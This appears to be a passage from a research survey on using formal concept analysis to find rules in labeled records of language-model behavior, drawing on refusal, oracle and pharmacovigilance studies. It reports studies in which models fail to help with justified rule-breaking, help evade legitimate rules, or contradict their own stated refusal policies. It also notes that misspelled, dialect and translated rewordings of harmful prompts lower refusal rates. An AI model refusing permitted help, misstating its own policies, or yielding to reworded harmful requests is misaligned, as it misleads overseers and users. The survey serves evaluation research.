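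Such gaps are normal in behavioral data. One judge may recognize refusals reliably but know nothing about medicine, while another can only tell whether a request is medical. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* proposes treating a group of such judges as a single expert that gives incomplete counterexamples.

### Experts who disagree

A group can act as one expert only if its members don't contradict each other. Judges of model behavior will often disagree, for example about whether "I'd rather not" is a refusal. In *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts*, Felde and Stumme (2021) advise against merging views, for example by majority vote, because the majority can be wrong and a small change in the data can lead to a very different set of valid rules.

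The 2021 paper instead keeps the views apart and uses conditions to record where each rule holds. In an example about public transport in Kassel, the objects are bus and tram lines, the attributes are times of day, and the conditions are weekdays, Saturdays and Sundays. Every line that runs in the early morning also runs during working hours, whatever the day. The rule that every line running during working hours also runs in the evening holds only on Sundays, because tram line 7 is an exception on Saturdays and bus line 55 is an exception from Monday to Friday. The same scheme would work with judges or successive versions of a model as the conditions. A reviewer could then see, for example, that R → A holds for the last two versions but not for the first.

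*Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts* (Felde and Stumme, 2022) extends the idea to experts who also have gaps in their knowledge. For each attribute in a proposed conclusion, each expert answers yes, no with a counterexample, or "I do not know". When an expert does not know, the program adds an artificial counterexample, an imaginary object that has all the attributes in the premise but lacks the one being asked about. The program accepts only the part of the conclusion to which every expert has said yes.

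The result is a complete basis of the rules that hold in every expert's view, and it is as short as possible apart from any background rules. One uninformed expert can therefore block a rule that all the others know to be true. Felde and Stumme accept this drawback because the log of answers records where it happens. The log contains the rules that only artificial counterexamples have blocked, the rules that most experts accept, and the records that two experts describe differently. They recommend resolving conflicts in a separate discussion afterwards. However, an error that all the experts share enters the basis, so several judges built on the same language model offer less protection than the same number of independent judges.

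### Language models as the expert

Human experts tire of long lists of similar questions, but a language model can answer thousands for a few cents. Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, tested small language models as experts on rare diseases that cause ataxia, a loss of coordination. The objects were diseases, and the attributes were symptoms and signs such as tremor or dysarthria (slurred speech). A typical question was whether every disease with ataxia, cerebellar atrophy and tremor also has dysarthria.

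The system starts with 10 or 20 attributes and no diseases. For each candidate rule, it retrieves passages from short disease definitions, and the language model uses them to look for a disease that has every attribute in the premise but lacks at least one in the conclusion. The model checks up to ten diseases. If it confirms a counterexample, the system adds that disease to the table; otherwise, the system accepts the rule. If the evidence for a symptom is unclear, the system treats the symptom as absent. After each round, it adds attributes from a fixed list, and it runs for up to 20 rounds.

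Yang and Lee compared the results with a curated table that the models never saw, which has 122 diseases, 160 attributes and 1,398 crosses. Precision is the share of scorable rules that hold for all the diseases in that table. Recall is the share of the curated table's canonical basis that follows from the accepted rules.

| Model | Starting attributes | Accepted rules | Scorable rules | Precision | Recall |
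|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 10 | 99 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 20 | 172 | 57 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10 | 298 | 43 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 20 | 404 | 98 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 10 | 263 | 11 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 20 | 544 | 67 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Most accepted rules couldn't be scored because they contained attributes that didn't match any in the curated table. Of the rules that could be scored, most were false in five of the six runs. A typical false rule was that diseases with ataxia and gait disturbance always involve dysarthria and gait ataxia. It sounds plausible, and the system accepted it because its search found no exception.

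The models' answers were also inconsistent. In the runs with 20 starting attributes, the system logged 57 contradictions for Gemma, 132 for Llama and 105 for Qwen. In many of these, a disease in the table broke an accepted rule. The system rechecked the entries involved and corrected six for Gemma, none for Llama and eight for Qwen, but it never withdrew a rule. This violates the second of Borchmann's conditions, so the theorem about the final basis doesn't apply. Yang and Lee call the output an explored set of implications for an expert to inspect before anyone relies on it, and they don't claim that it is a canonical basis.

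Part of the difficulty was that the definitions are short and often omit symptoms that the curated table includes. In a further test, Yang and Lee dropped the exploration and had GPT-4o-mini judge all 19,520 pairs of diseases and attributes, at a total cost of $0.38. Only 22% of the crosses it assigned were correct, and it found 54% of the real ones. Yet 91% of the rules computed from the model's table were true, with a recall of 0.36. One reason may be that a false rule is kept only if none of the 122 diseases contradicts it, rather than none of ten candidates. Another may be that some rules count as true only because no disease in the curated table satisfies their premise. Even so, if labeling every record is affordable, it is probably better to do that first and ask the expert only about what the labeled table leaves open.

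Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with a different learning algorithm. The algorithm reconstructs an ontology, a formal description of how the categories in a field relate, from yes/no questions such as whether algae are a subcategory of plants. When a program answered every question correctly from the original ontology, the algorithm achieved F1 scores between 0.88 and 1 on five small ontologies. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect score. When four open language models answered instead, the average scores on the same ontologies fell to between 0.28 and 0.48, a drop that comes from the answers because the algorithm was the same.

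The models accepted false statements and rejected true ones. They could also reject a statement that followed from others they had accepted, or change their answer when asked again. Magnini and colleagues handled the last two problems by treating everything that follows from the accepted statements as true and by storing only the first answer to each question. These measures make the answers consistent, as the theory requires, but don't correct wrong answers.

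Some models also tended to answer "True" to long questions. This is a particular problem for attribute exploration because its premises are often longer than necessary. Magnini and colleagues removed redundant terms and split long questions into shorter ones, which raised Mistral's score from about 0.5 to about 0.7. The same steps would work for implications.

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small. Current models would probably score better. But even a stronger model can't find a symptom that the text it is given doesn't mention, and it can still accept a rule because it missed an exception.

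Asking a language model fewer questions may also help. Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, consulted one only when a conventional program could not confidently decide whether two terms from different ontologies meant the same thing. Their system ranked in the top two overall in the biomedical track of a 2025 competition. They also compared the language models with simulated experts that gave wrong answers at fixed rates of up to 30%. Attribute exploration would benefit from the same kind of test on a domain whose basis is already known, before anyone trusts a model's answers about a domain whose basis is unknown.

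Finding good counterexamples is a separate skill from answering yes or no. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models repeatedly attack and repair definitions of everyday concepts such as "game" or "neighbor". Five human raters with philosophical training judged 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 cases where a rater and Opus disagreed, the rater had rejected the counterexample. The raters often disagreed with each other too. By Opus's judgments, which were more lenient than the raters', 69% of the first attacks on a definition were valid, but only 17% to 30% were valid from the sixth round on, when the definitions had become more refined.

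Exploration also moves from simple rules that are easy to break to narrow ones like HRAW → M. But unlike a counterexample to a definition of "game", a counterexample to a rule about a model's behavior doesn't have to be imagined. The language model only needs to suggest prompts. The model under study then produces a real response, and the only thing left to dispute is whether the response's labels are right.

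## What has formal concept analysis contributed to knowledge discovery?

Knowledge discovery is the search for useful regularities in large datasets. Formal concept analysis has helped people find mislabeled police reports, screen drugs for side effects and group logs of running programs. Most of these people looked at parts of the concept lattice or at rules that someone had selected, and they rarely read a canonical basis. The table covers five applications that are described in enough detail to judge.

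| Material | Objects | Attributes | What people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program traces | 2 to 270 in each of 17 tables | 3 to 611 | Groups of traces from the lattice |
| Police reports | 4,814 | Up to 14 at a time | Lattice diagrams |
| Drug safety reports | 3,249 | 1,555 | Concepts that passed a statistical test |
| Wikidata entries | 7,693 to 429,207 in each of five tables | 9 to 45 | The canonical basis |
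| Windows event log | 10,306 | 11 | A lattice diagram and eight selected rules |

None of these projects used attribute exploration.

### Labeling program traces in groups

The closest precedent for reviewing model transcripts comes from software engineering. Ammons (2003) presents Strauss, a program that learns how to use a software library correctly from traces, which are logs of the calls that existing programs make to the library. For example, a C program that opens a file with fopen should close it with fclose, but one that opens a channel to another program with popen should close it with pclose. Some of the logged programs contain mistakes, so a person has to separate the good traces from the bad before Strauss can learn the right rule.

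Ammons built a tool called Cable that lets users label traces in groups. The objects are traces, and the attributes are the steps a trace takes through an automaton, a diagram of the possible sequences of calls. Cable computes the concept lattice, and the user picks a concept, looks at a summary of its traces and labels them all at once. One concept might contain every trace that calls both popen and pclose, all of which are good. After labeling those, the user can move up to the concept that contains every trace that calls popen. The traces still unlabeled there never call pclose, so the user can label them all as bad.

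Ammons tested Cable on 17 sets of traces from programs that use X11, a windowing system. He counted each inspection of a group and each labeling command as one operation, and compared Cable with labeling each distinct trace individually. Labeling took 381 operations in total with Cable and 1,276 without it. In one case it took 28 instead of 224. Cable made little difference for some of the sets with fewer than ten distinct traces.

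The lattice itself, and not only the user's skill, reduces the work of labeling. Ammons also simulated users who work down from the top of the lattice in random order and label a group whenever all its unlabeled traces should get the same label. On average, these simulated users needed fewer operations than labeling trace by trace on 14 of the 17 sets. One of the three exceptions had an automaton with 224 steps, most of them irrelevant, which produced many meaningless groups.

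In a second experiment, a fellow student, David Mandelin, labeled 11 of the 17 sets both with and without Cable. Cable reduced the number of operations from 420 to 117, but labeling all 11 sets took about 60% longer with it, and it was faster on only four. This is probably because the summary of a large mixed group can be harder to understand than the individual traces. Cable might do better on larger sets, since the timed test left out the set with 270 traces, where grouping had saved the most operations. It might also do worse for other users, since Mandelin had written part of the tool.

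Grouping cannot separate good traces from bad ones if the attributes don't record what distinguishes them. Ammons gives the example of a routine that programs should call an even number of times. If the attributes record only whether a trace calls the routine, good and bad traces look identical and always end up in the same groups. Someone reviewing model transcripts would have the same problem if the labels recorded that a response contains a warning but not whether the warning is accurate.

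### Finding mislabeled police reports

Police officers in Amsterdam decide whether each report of a violent incident counts as domestic violence. The label can lead to a harsher sentence, and audits had found many mistakes. In *Formally analysing the concepts of domestic violence*, Poelmans, Elzinga and colleagues examined 4,814 reports from 2007, of which officers had labeled 1,657 as domestic violence. They first searched every report for 123 terms, such as "hit" and "my ex-husband". Lattice diagrams with more than 14 attributes were unreadable, so they combined the terms into clusters such as "acts of violence" and "family members".

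An analyst and a specialist in the subject studied the diagrams together, looked for concepts that contradicted their expectations and read the reports in them. For example, 61 reports had the domestic violence label but none of the listed terms for violence. In 19 of them, the victim had used words missing from the list, such as "strangle". The other 42 had the wrong label.

Another 58 reports mentioned relationship problems but did not have the label, and about 95% of them should have had it. In most of these, someone other than the victim had gone to the police, as when a father reported that his daughter's stepfather had abused her. Many of the rest described an attack by an ex-partner's new partner. Police policy treats this as domestic violence, but more than half of the officers had trouble with such cases.

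Some exceptions revealed a gap in the definition. In 37 reports without the label, the suspect and the victim lived at the same address, which in many cases was an institution such as a prison or a retirement home. Officers disagreed about how to classify these incidents, and after a long debate the police adopted guidelines based on whether one person depends on the other.

This way of working resembles attribute exploration, except that the Amsterdam team responded to exceptions by adding attributes, such as "institution", instead of objects.

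The team developed 13 rules for classifying reports automatically and applied them to 4,738 reports from 2006. By its count, the rules classified half of the reports correctly and left most of the others for a person to decide. They also settled 44% of the 1,157 reports that an older filter had set aside for manual checking. This would save about 43 hours of reading at five minutes per report, the minimum given by Poelmans and colleagues. Earlier neural networks had reached about 80% accuracy, but the police never put them into use.

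These figures depend on how the team treated exceptions. Among the 2006 reports that mention relationship problems, 364 had the domestic violence label and 61 did not. The team counted all 61 as mistakes by the officers. Most probably were, but in about 5% of the corresponding 2007 reports, the officers had been right to leave the label off. A review by people who did not know the rules would have been a stronger test.

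A canonical basis would have been of little use here because it contains only exact implications. With the officers' original labels, 12 of the 13 rules had exceptions in 2006. The only exact rule was that incest is domestic violence, with a support of three. The basis would have left out the other 12 rules, whose exceptions led the team to the mislabeled reports.

### Screening reports of side effects

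Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient can report the case to a national database, where specialists look for drugs and symptoms that occur together suspiciously often. In *Adverse Drug Reaction Mining in Pharmacovigilance data using Formal Concept Analysis*, Villerd, Toussaint and Lillo-Le Louët (2010) analyzed 3,249 French reports. The attributes were 976 drugs, 573 adverse effects and six categories of age and sex.

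The lattice had 13,178 concepts, far too many to read. The program therefore kept only those that met a standard criterion in drug safety. A combination must occur in at least three reports, pass a chi-squared test of association, and have a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2. For a drug d and an effect e, this ratio is

PRR = (share of reports with d that mention e) / (share of reports without d that mention e)

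For example, 98 reports list the antibiotic amoxicillin, and ten of these mention diarrhea. Of the other 3,151 reports, 14 mention diarrhea. The ratio is (10/98) / (14/3,151), or about 23.

Closure helps prevent unfair comparisons. If all the patients who took a certain drug and had a certain effect were men, the closure of that pair includes "male", and the program compares these patients only with other men. The closure also includes any second drug that all of them took, so the specialist sees it before attributing the effect to the first drug.

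The program found 786 suspicious pairs of a drug and an effect. On review, 744 were already known in the same or a similar form, 14 were false alarms and 28 needed further investigation. The program also found 183 suspicious combinations of two drugs with an effect, including 19 in which neither drug was known to cause the effect. The specialists could not say how many of the 183 were real interactions, because their field has no agreed definition of a drug interaction.

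Villerd and colleagues report that the method detected every side effect known from earlier studies. This is good evidence that the results are sound, but it does not show that the lattice detected more than a simple test of every pair would have, or that it saved the specialists time.

One of the false alarms linked cough to hydrochlorothiazide, a drug for high blood pressure. The real cause was ACE inhibitors, a family of drugs that patients were taking with it. Each ACE inhibitor occurred with cough in fewer reports than hydrochlorothiazide did. The proposed remedy is to add an attribute for the whole family. Labels for model behavior can be too narrow in the same way. If a table has separate columns for five kinds of refusal but none for refusals in general, a rule about all refusals may not show up.

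The lattice also pointed to errors in the data. Two of the drugs, trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole, come in the same pill. Of the 68 reports that list the first, 67 also list the second, so the remaining report is probably incomplete. That one report makes the implication from trimethoprim to sulfamethoxazole fail and creates an extra concept for trimethoprim alone.

A measure called stability detects such concepts. It is the share of all subsets of a concept's records whose members have exactly the concept's intent in common. In the eight-record table, RA covers t1, t2 and t4, but t1 and t2 also share H. Only four of the eight subsets, those that include t4, have exactly RA in common, so the stability is 0.5. A concept that depends on a single record in this way can't have a stability above 0.5. Villerd and colleagues selected the 20 concepts with at least 20 reports and a stability below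 0.5, and a specialist checked the report that stood out in each. The report looked wrong in 19 of the 20 cases.

### Reading the implications themselves

Wikidata is a free database that volunteers edit. Its entries consist of statements, such as who a person's spouse is. In *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata*, Hanika, Marx and Stumme (2019) built tables with entries as objects and types of statement as attributes. A cross means that the entry has at least one statement of that type. They then computed the full canonical basis for each of five themes.

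| Theme | Entries | Attributes | Rules in the basis | Rules with any support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awards | 429,207 | 27 | 280 | 17 |
| Family | 307,330 | 10 | 46 | 46 |
| Mathematics | 36,913 | 45 | 752 | 71 |
| Spacecraft | 7,693 | 20 | 157 | 125 |
| Time | 216,865 | 9 | 27 | 0 |

The bases are short compared with the tables, but only 259 of their 1,262 rules have any support. The other 1,003 show only that certain combinations of statements never occur together, so a reader who wants to know what the entries have in common could skip them.

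Some of the supported rules are sensible, such as the rule that an entry with an identifier from the Nobel Prize website always has a statement about an award. Others hold by coincidence. Every entry with statements about a godparent and a partner also has one about a sibling, but only seven entries support this rule, and it is not true of people in general.

Because the data has gaps, the basis omits rules that should hold. For example, if one entry names a man as someone's father, his own entry should name a child. The basis does not contain this rule because 1,634 real people are exceptions. For Wikidata's editors, a list of such exceptions may be more useful than the basis, because it shows which statements to add.

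Hanika and colleagues also looked for more rules of this kind by computing rules that allow exceptions. They gave each rule's confidence, which is the share of objects satisfying the premise that also satisfy the conclusion. One rule, with a confidence of 99.8%, is that anyone with a nomination and an identifier for the National Medal of Arts has received an award. The only exception is the filmmaker Albert Maysles, whose entry lacked the statement about the award.

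Hanika and colleagues chose the interesting rules themselves and left a study with Wikidata editors to future work. They also did no thorough statistical evaluation, arguing that cross-validation would not be meaningful because the bases are sound, complete and unique. But these properties don't show that an editor would find the rules useful.

In a 2025 application to digital forensics, the canonical basis was an intermediate step. Antoni, Sokol and colleagues, in *Formal concept analysis and attribute dependencies of NIST data leakage case*, analyzed 10,306 events from a Windows log. The log comes from a staged data theft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology designed to test investigative tools. With 11 attributes, the lattice had 26 concepts, few enough for a single diagram. The team computed the canonical basis, added a list of rules with exceptions, and presented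 eight rules from the two lists, four of them exact.

In most of the eight rules, administrative events appear in an older log format, which 63% of all events use anyway. In another, every event between midnight and six in the morning fell on a weekend. Only about 1% of the events happened at night, and Antoni and colleagues suspect that this rule may come from how the data were filtered. Two of the rules have longer premises than they need. For example, one starts with "night and weekend", although "night" would be enough.

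The log contains both normal and malicious activity, so one could have checked whether the events that break the rules belong to the theft. The study reports neither such a check nor a review by an investigator.

### What the successful projects have in common

Only one of the five studies, the one on program traces, compared the method with another way for people to do the same task, and its result depended on whether one counted decisions or minutes. This gap seems common. Borchmann, Penaloza and Wang, who used formal concept analysis to suggest which software component is responsible for a bug report, left the comparison with other classifiers to future work. None of the five studies gave some reviewers a canonical basis and others a different summary of the same data, so they provide no direct evidence that exact implications help people more than other summaries do.

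The clearest practical results came from the traces, the police reports and the drug reports. In each case, people needed to look at only a small part of the data at a time. The lattices in Cable had at most 680 concepts, and the police team never used more than 14 attributes in a diagram. The drug safety table was much wider, but its reviewers saw one suspicious combination at a time, along with the concepts around it.

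The attributes in these tables were also reliable, because most of them came from mechanical checks, such as whether a trace takes a particular step or a report contains a particular term. The police officers' own labels were much less reliable, but the team could find the mistakes by comparing them with the columns of search terms. A behavioral table in which a language model assigns every label would have no such columns. Adding a few that a simple program can fill in, such as whether the response contains the word "sorry", would probably be worthwhile.

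Finally, someone who knew the subject could read the records behind a surprising result. The police team saw from the diagram that 58 reports mentioned relationship problems but lacked the domestic violence label, and had to read those reports to learn that officers had usually mislabeled them. Reviewers of model behavior would need the same access, with links from each rule to its supporting transcripts and from each near-rule to its exceptions.

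## How do records of model behavior become a table of attributes?

An implication can only include attributes that have a column in the table, so the choice of columns limits what a basis can reveal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. If an analyst pools responses from all these models in one table, the implication R → A (every refusal contains an apology) fails. Without a column recording which model wrote each response, no other implication can show which models it fails for.

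Formal concept analysis deliberately leaves the analyst to choose how to convert data into a yes/no table. In *Scaling Dimension*, Ganter, Hanika and Hirth (2023) explain that restricting the method to such tables separates the formal analysis, which is objective, from the interpretation of the data, which is not. They describe the conversion as an act of interpretation that is neither unambiguous nor automatic.

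### What a row stands for

The same two columns can produce quite different rules depending on what a row is:

| Each row is | Meaning of R → A |
|---|---|
| One response | Every refusal includes an apology |
| One conversation | Every conversation with a refusal also has an apology somewhere |
| One prompt, labeled by the majority of several responses | If the model usually refuses a prompt, it usually apologizes when answering it |
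| One model | Every model that ever refuses also apologizes at some point |

In the second case, the apology could be for a spelling mistake ten turns before the refusal. In the third, the rule can hold even though some refusals lack an apology. Suppose one of three responses refuses and apologizes, another refuses without apologizing, and the last apologizes but complies. Two responses refuse and two apologize, so the row gets a cross for both refusal and apology.

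Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and labeled each of the 3,200 responses separately. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, collected three responses to each prompt and kept the majority label. Mittal also asked four models to state their policy for each of 45 categories of harmful requests, and sorted the answers into types such as "absolute" (the model claims to refuse without exception). If the 45 categories were rows and the models' stated policies were columns, implications could be used to compare models, for example to test whether Llama claims absolute refusal in every category where GPT-4.1 does.

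The choice of row also affects how much evidence a rule's support provides. If an analyst uses one row per response, a single prompt sent to 16 models contributes 16 rows, so a rule with a support of 16 may depend on the wording of that one prompt. Printing the number of distinct prompts next to the support would help.

### Columns for the request and columns for the response

Some columns describe the input, such as the topic of the request, the model and its settings. Test designers usually know these values because they chose them. Other columns describe the behavior, and a judge has to fill them in. Different kinds of judges make different mistakes. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 apply a codebook that people had written and tested. Mittal used a program that looks for 48 refusal phrases, and passed only the ambiguous responses to a language model.

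Rules from input to behavior, such as H → RA, describe what the model does with a given kind of request, and rules from behavior to input, such as RAW → HM, describe when the model behaves in a certain way. A rule between two input columns describes only the test set, so it doesn't belong in a summary of the model.

Some rules between behavior columns hold only because of how people labeled the responses. Li and colleagues coded apologies, expressions of empathy and other features only in responses that did not comply with the request. In a table of their labels, "apology → non-compliance" would be exact and have large support, but only because nobody looked for apologies in the other responses.

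Mittal's study reports 14,072 violations, meaning responses that contradict the policy the model had stated. All of them came from one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, so "violation implies SORRY-Bench" is an exact implication with a support of 14,072. Mittal takes this as a sign that the violations are genuine. But under the study's scoring rules, a model that claims absolute refusal also commits a violation if it answers a harmless prompt from another benchmark, XSTest. Three of the four models refused only 36% to 41% of the XSTest prompts, so the absence of violations there is probably a result of how the study scored the responses.

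### Turning categories and scores into yes/no columns

Many labels have more than two values. A request belongs to one of several harm categories, a severity score runs from 1 to 4, and a response can have any number of words. Conceptual scaling converts such data into attributes. The name comes from measurement theory and doesn't refer to dataset size.

A scale is a small formal context, with the possible values as rows and yes/no attributes as columns. The analyst chooses one scale for each column of the original data. A program then replaces that column with the scale's columns, and fills them in for each record by copying the scale's row for that record's value. Ganter and colleagues stress that only the choice of scales requires judgment.

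A nominal scale has one column per value and suits unordered categories. The harm categories of Li and colleagues would become 14 columns, with one cross in each row.

An ordinal scale has one column per threshold. *On the Lattice of Conceptual Measurements* (2020) gives school grades and answers on a Likert scale (such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree") as examples of ordered data. In the invented table below, the severity score is followed by its ordinal scale and then a column for refusals. The scale omits "at least 1" because every record would meet that threshold.

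| Record | Severity score | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | | | | |
| u2 | 1 | | | | × |
| u3 | 2 | × | | | |
| u4 | 2 | × | | | × |
| u5 | 3 | × | × | | × |
| u6 | 4 | × | × | × | × |

The rule "severity at least 3 → refusal" holds here. With a nominal scale, it would take two rules, one for a score of 3 and one for a score of 4. A nominal scale could not express the rule "every response with a warning answers a request of severity 3 or 4" at all, because implications have no "or". An ordinal scale turns some either/or statements into single attributes, such as "severity at least 3".

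An interval scale, which the literature calls interordinal, has columns for both "at least" and "at most". It suits quantities such as response length, where a rule might be that all refusals of medical requests have 50 to 200 words. Kuznetsov counts one column per value for nominal scaling and two per value for interordinal scaling. Word counts could therefore need thousands of columns, so an analyst would normally choose a few cut points.

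One way to choose attributes is to start from good examples. Rodríguez-Jiménez, Cordero and colleagues (2016), in *Optimization in Engine Design via Formal Concept Analysis using Negative Attributes*, took the two best of five engine configurations and noted the range of their values for each part. A configuration got a cross for each part whose value fell within that range. A reviewer could similarly find the range of lengths among responses that people had rated highly, then mark each response whose length falls within it.

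*Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (Ignatov, 2017) mentions a two-sided scale for answers with two opposite poles, such as "agree", "rather agree", "rather disagree" and "disagree". With this scale, "agree" can imply "rather agree" without either implying "rather disagree" or "disagree".

The wrong scale can give a column a meaning nobody intended. In an example from Ganter and colleagues, a nominal column for "small" leaves out everything labeled "very small". An ordered column for "at most large" leaves out objects with no recorded size, even if the size is missing only because it was unremarkable. In behavioral data, a missing severity score might mean that the request was harmless or that nobody rated it, and these cases need separate treatment.

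Thresholds also determine which rules are exact. If another record had a severity of 3 and no refusal, the rule for "at least 3" would have an exception, but the rule for "at least 4" would still hold. An analyst who keeps moving the threshold will usually find a rule with no exceptions, so it is better to fix the thresholds before computing anything.

### Columns for what is absent

Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues add the negation of every attribute to a table. This doubles the number of columns and allows rules about attributes that an object lacks, such as their example that cyclists with short, sharp accelerations are not great climbers.

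Adding the negation of each attribute to the eight-record table turns its five attributes into ten. One of the new rules is that a refusal of a non-medical request never includes a warning. This rule adds no information because it is the contrapositive of RW → M, which already holds in the table. But it has a support of two records (t1 and t4), while RW → M has a support of one (t2).

Negation can also capture some of the either/or statements that ordinary implications cannot express. If t5 is left out of the table, adding a column for "no refusal" gives the rule that an apology without a refusal always comes with a warning.

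A negated column is justified only if an empty cell means that the attribute is absent. Felde and Stumme note that the standard reading is weaker, since an empty cell can also mean that it doesn't matter whether the object has the attribute. The data of Li and colleagues has no code for apologies in compliant responses. A program that automatically negated the apology column would therefore record "no apology" for all of these responses, including any that contained an apology. Both the "apology" and "no apology" columns should stay empty for them.

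Even a correct negation may be too broad. For example, Li and colleagues label responses as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. "Not full compliance" covers the last two, so a reader who takes it to mean a refusal would mistake partial answers for refusals. *Formal Concept Analysis with Three Types of Negation* (2026) distinguishes contradictory, opposite and intermediary negation.

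Most responses lack most attributes, so negating every column would also fill the basis with rules about absent attributes. It seems better to negate only the columns where absence matters to the reviewer, such as the one that records whether a response includes a warning.

### Keeping the scale out of the results

Every scale adds its own implications to the table. For example, a severity of at least 4 is always at least 3. Under a nominal scale, no record has two values at once, so any two values together imply every attribute, with zero support. The same is true of an attribute and its negation. These implications hold whatever the responses are, so a reviewer learns nothing about the model from them.

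Rules that are already known can be supplied as background knowledge, as in attribute exploration, leaving only the implications that don't follow from them to compute. Felde and Stumme define a canonical basis relative to such a list of rules. Their definition differs from the usual one only in requiring every pseudo-intent to obey all the background rules as well.

For records u1 to u6, the ordinary canonical basis has two rules:

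- severity at least 3 → severity at least 2, refusal
- severity at least 4 → severity at least 2, severity at least 3, refusal

The rule "severity at least 4 → refusal" follows from "severity at least 3 → refusal", although it looks like a separate finding about the most severe requests. With "at least 3 → at least 2" and "at least 4 → at least 3" as background, only "severity at least 3 → refusal" remains.

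The rule that apologies occur only in non-compliant responses can go on the same list, as can any other rule that follows from the labeling guide. A program should first check that every rule on the list holds. If one fails, the labels or the conversion probably contain a mistake.

### An illustration with the Blind Refusal dataset

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studies whether language models help people get around rules that don't deserve to be obeyed. In one case, a journalist wants to evade an authoritarian government's censorship. The study reports rates and does not compute an implication basis, so what follows only illustrates how its data could become a formal context.

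The dataset has 1,290 invented requests, divided into five families. In four families, there is a reason to break the rule: the authority is illegitimate, the rule itself is unjust or absurd, its application is unfair, or the situation justifies an exception. The fifth is a control group in which the rule deserves to be followed. Each request also involves one of 19 types of authority, such as a national government, a school or a landlord. Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 model configurations and collected about 23,200 responses. Of the 19,430 responses outside the control group, 14,650 did not help the user.

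A language model judged each response on two dimensions. The first is whether it helps, refuses outright or deflects, for example by offering sympathy or general information. The second is whether it engages with the reason for breaking the rule. With one row per response and nominal scales throughout, the table would have 47 columns:

| Data | Describes | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Family of reasons | Request | 5 |
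| Type of authority | Request | 19 |
| Model configuration | Model | 18 |
| Helps, refuses outright or deflects | Response | 3 |
| Engages with the reason: yes or no | Response | 2 |

The study counts deflections as refusals. An implication can't have "refuses outright or deflects" as its conclusion, so the analyst would need a 48th column for "does not help".

In the table with 47 columns, 338 pairs of columns are mutually exclusive because they represent different values of the same variable. The design also leaves out seven combinations as implausible, such as a club with illegitimate authority. All of these exclusions belong in the background knowledge. Because each row has exactly five crosses and at most 10,260 different rows are possible, many responses would have identical rows. Merging them doesn't change the rules, but the program must keep a count for each merged row or the support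 will be wrong.

An implication could show whether a configuration ever helps a user evade a rule that deserves to be followed. Grok-4 does, since it helped in 33.5% of the control cases. For a more restrictive configuration, the implication "this configuration, control case → does not help" might hold without exception, and its support would be the number of control cases.

The study's central question is how much more often models help when a rule is unjust. They helped in 24.6% of those cases and in 4.2% of the control cases. An implication could not show this difference because it must hold without exception, and the models helped in only some of the cases in each group. The basis would therefore have no rule about helping for either group as a whole.

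The basis would also contain rules that hold by chance. Some combinations of reason and authority have only five requests. If a model refuses each one independently with 75% probability, it will refuse all five about 24% of the time. With 18 configurations and dozens of combinations, there would be many such rules.

### Labels that nobody designed

Everyday transcripts don't come with a list of reasons and authorities, so an analyst can ask a language model to read a sample, propose labels and then apply them to the whole collection. This is quick, but the proposed labels often overlap. If one is "apologizes" and another is "expresses regret", the basis will include rules that connect them just because the labels have similar meanings. A second run may also propose different labels, and the analyst then can't compare the two bases.

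Labels drawn from the data also can't show which behaviors are absent from it. Li and colleagues built their codebook from research on how people refuse requests, then revised it in three rounds of trial coding. The codebook includes hedging, such as "I'm not sure I can", because people often soften refusals this way. The judge found no hedging in any model's refusals. Someone who derived the labels from the responses alone would not have created a column for hedging, and would have missed its absence.

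Clustering is another source of columns. Li and colleagues grouped their 14 harm categories into five clusters by response features, such as how often the models apologized or showed empathy. Suicide and self-harm formed its own cluster, where responses showed the most empathy. Using these clusters as input columns and then presenting "self-harm cluster → empathy" as a discovery would be circular, because the response features defined the clusters. Clusters based only on the text of the requests avoid this problem, but someone still has to decide what each one means.

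Even well-designed columns lose information. A row with crosses for refusal and apology doesn't show which came first. If the order matters, it needs its own column, like Li and colleagues' code for explanations that come before the refusal. Columns also lose degree. Their code for a safer alternative records whether the response contains one, but not how good it is.

The wording of a response is harder to recover. When a user asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they had thoughts of harming others. The judge labeled this empathy. Li and colleagues think such a response may come across as an accusation. A rule about empathy would cover both this response and a kind reply to someone in distress, and only someone who read the transcript would notice the difference.

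### Test prompts and everyday use

A rule that holds for every prompt in a test set may fail when someone rewords a request. Mittal tested four models on 450 harmful prompts and on 9,000 variations of them, including misspelled, dialect and translated versions. All four refused the variations less often than the originals.

| Model | Refusal rate, original prompts | Refusal rate, variations |
|---|---|---|
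| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 75% |

The original set has ten prompts per category. A model might refuse all ten but still answer many of the variations. The implication "this category → refusal" would then be exact for the original set.

Li and colleagues found more stability when they repeated their study with 13 of the models and 262 prompts, 124 of them new. The rates of the refusal features differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average. This is reassuring for a summary based on rates, but less so for exact rules, because a single new exception breaks a rule.

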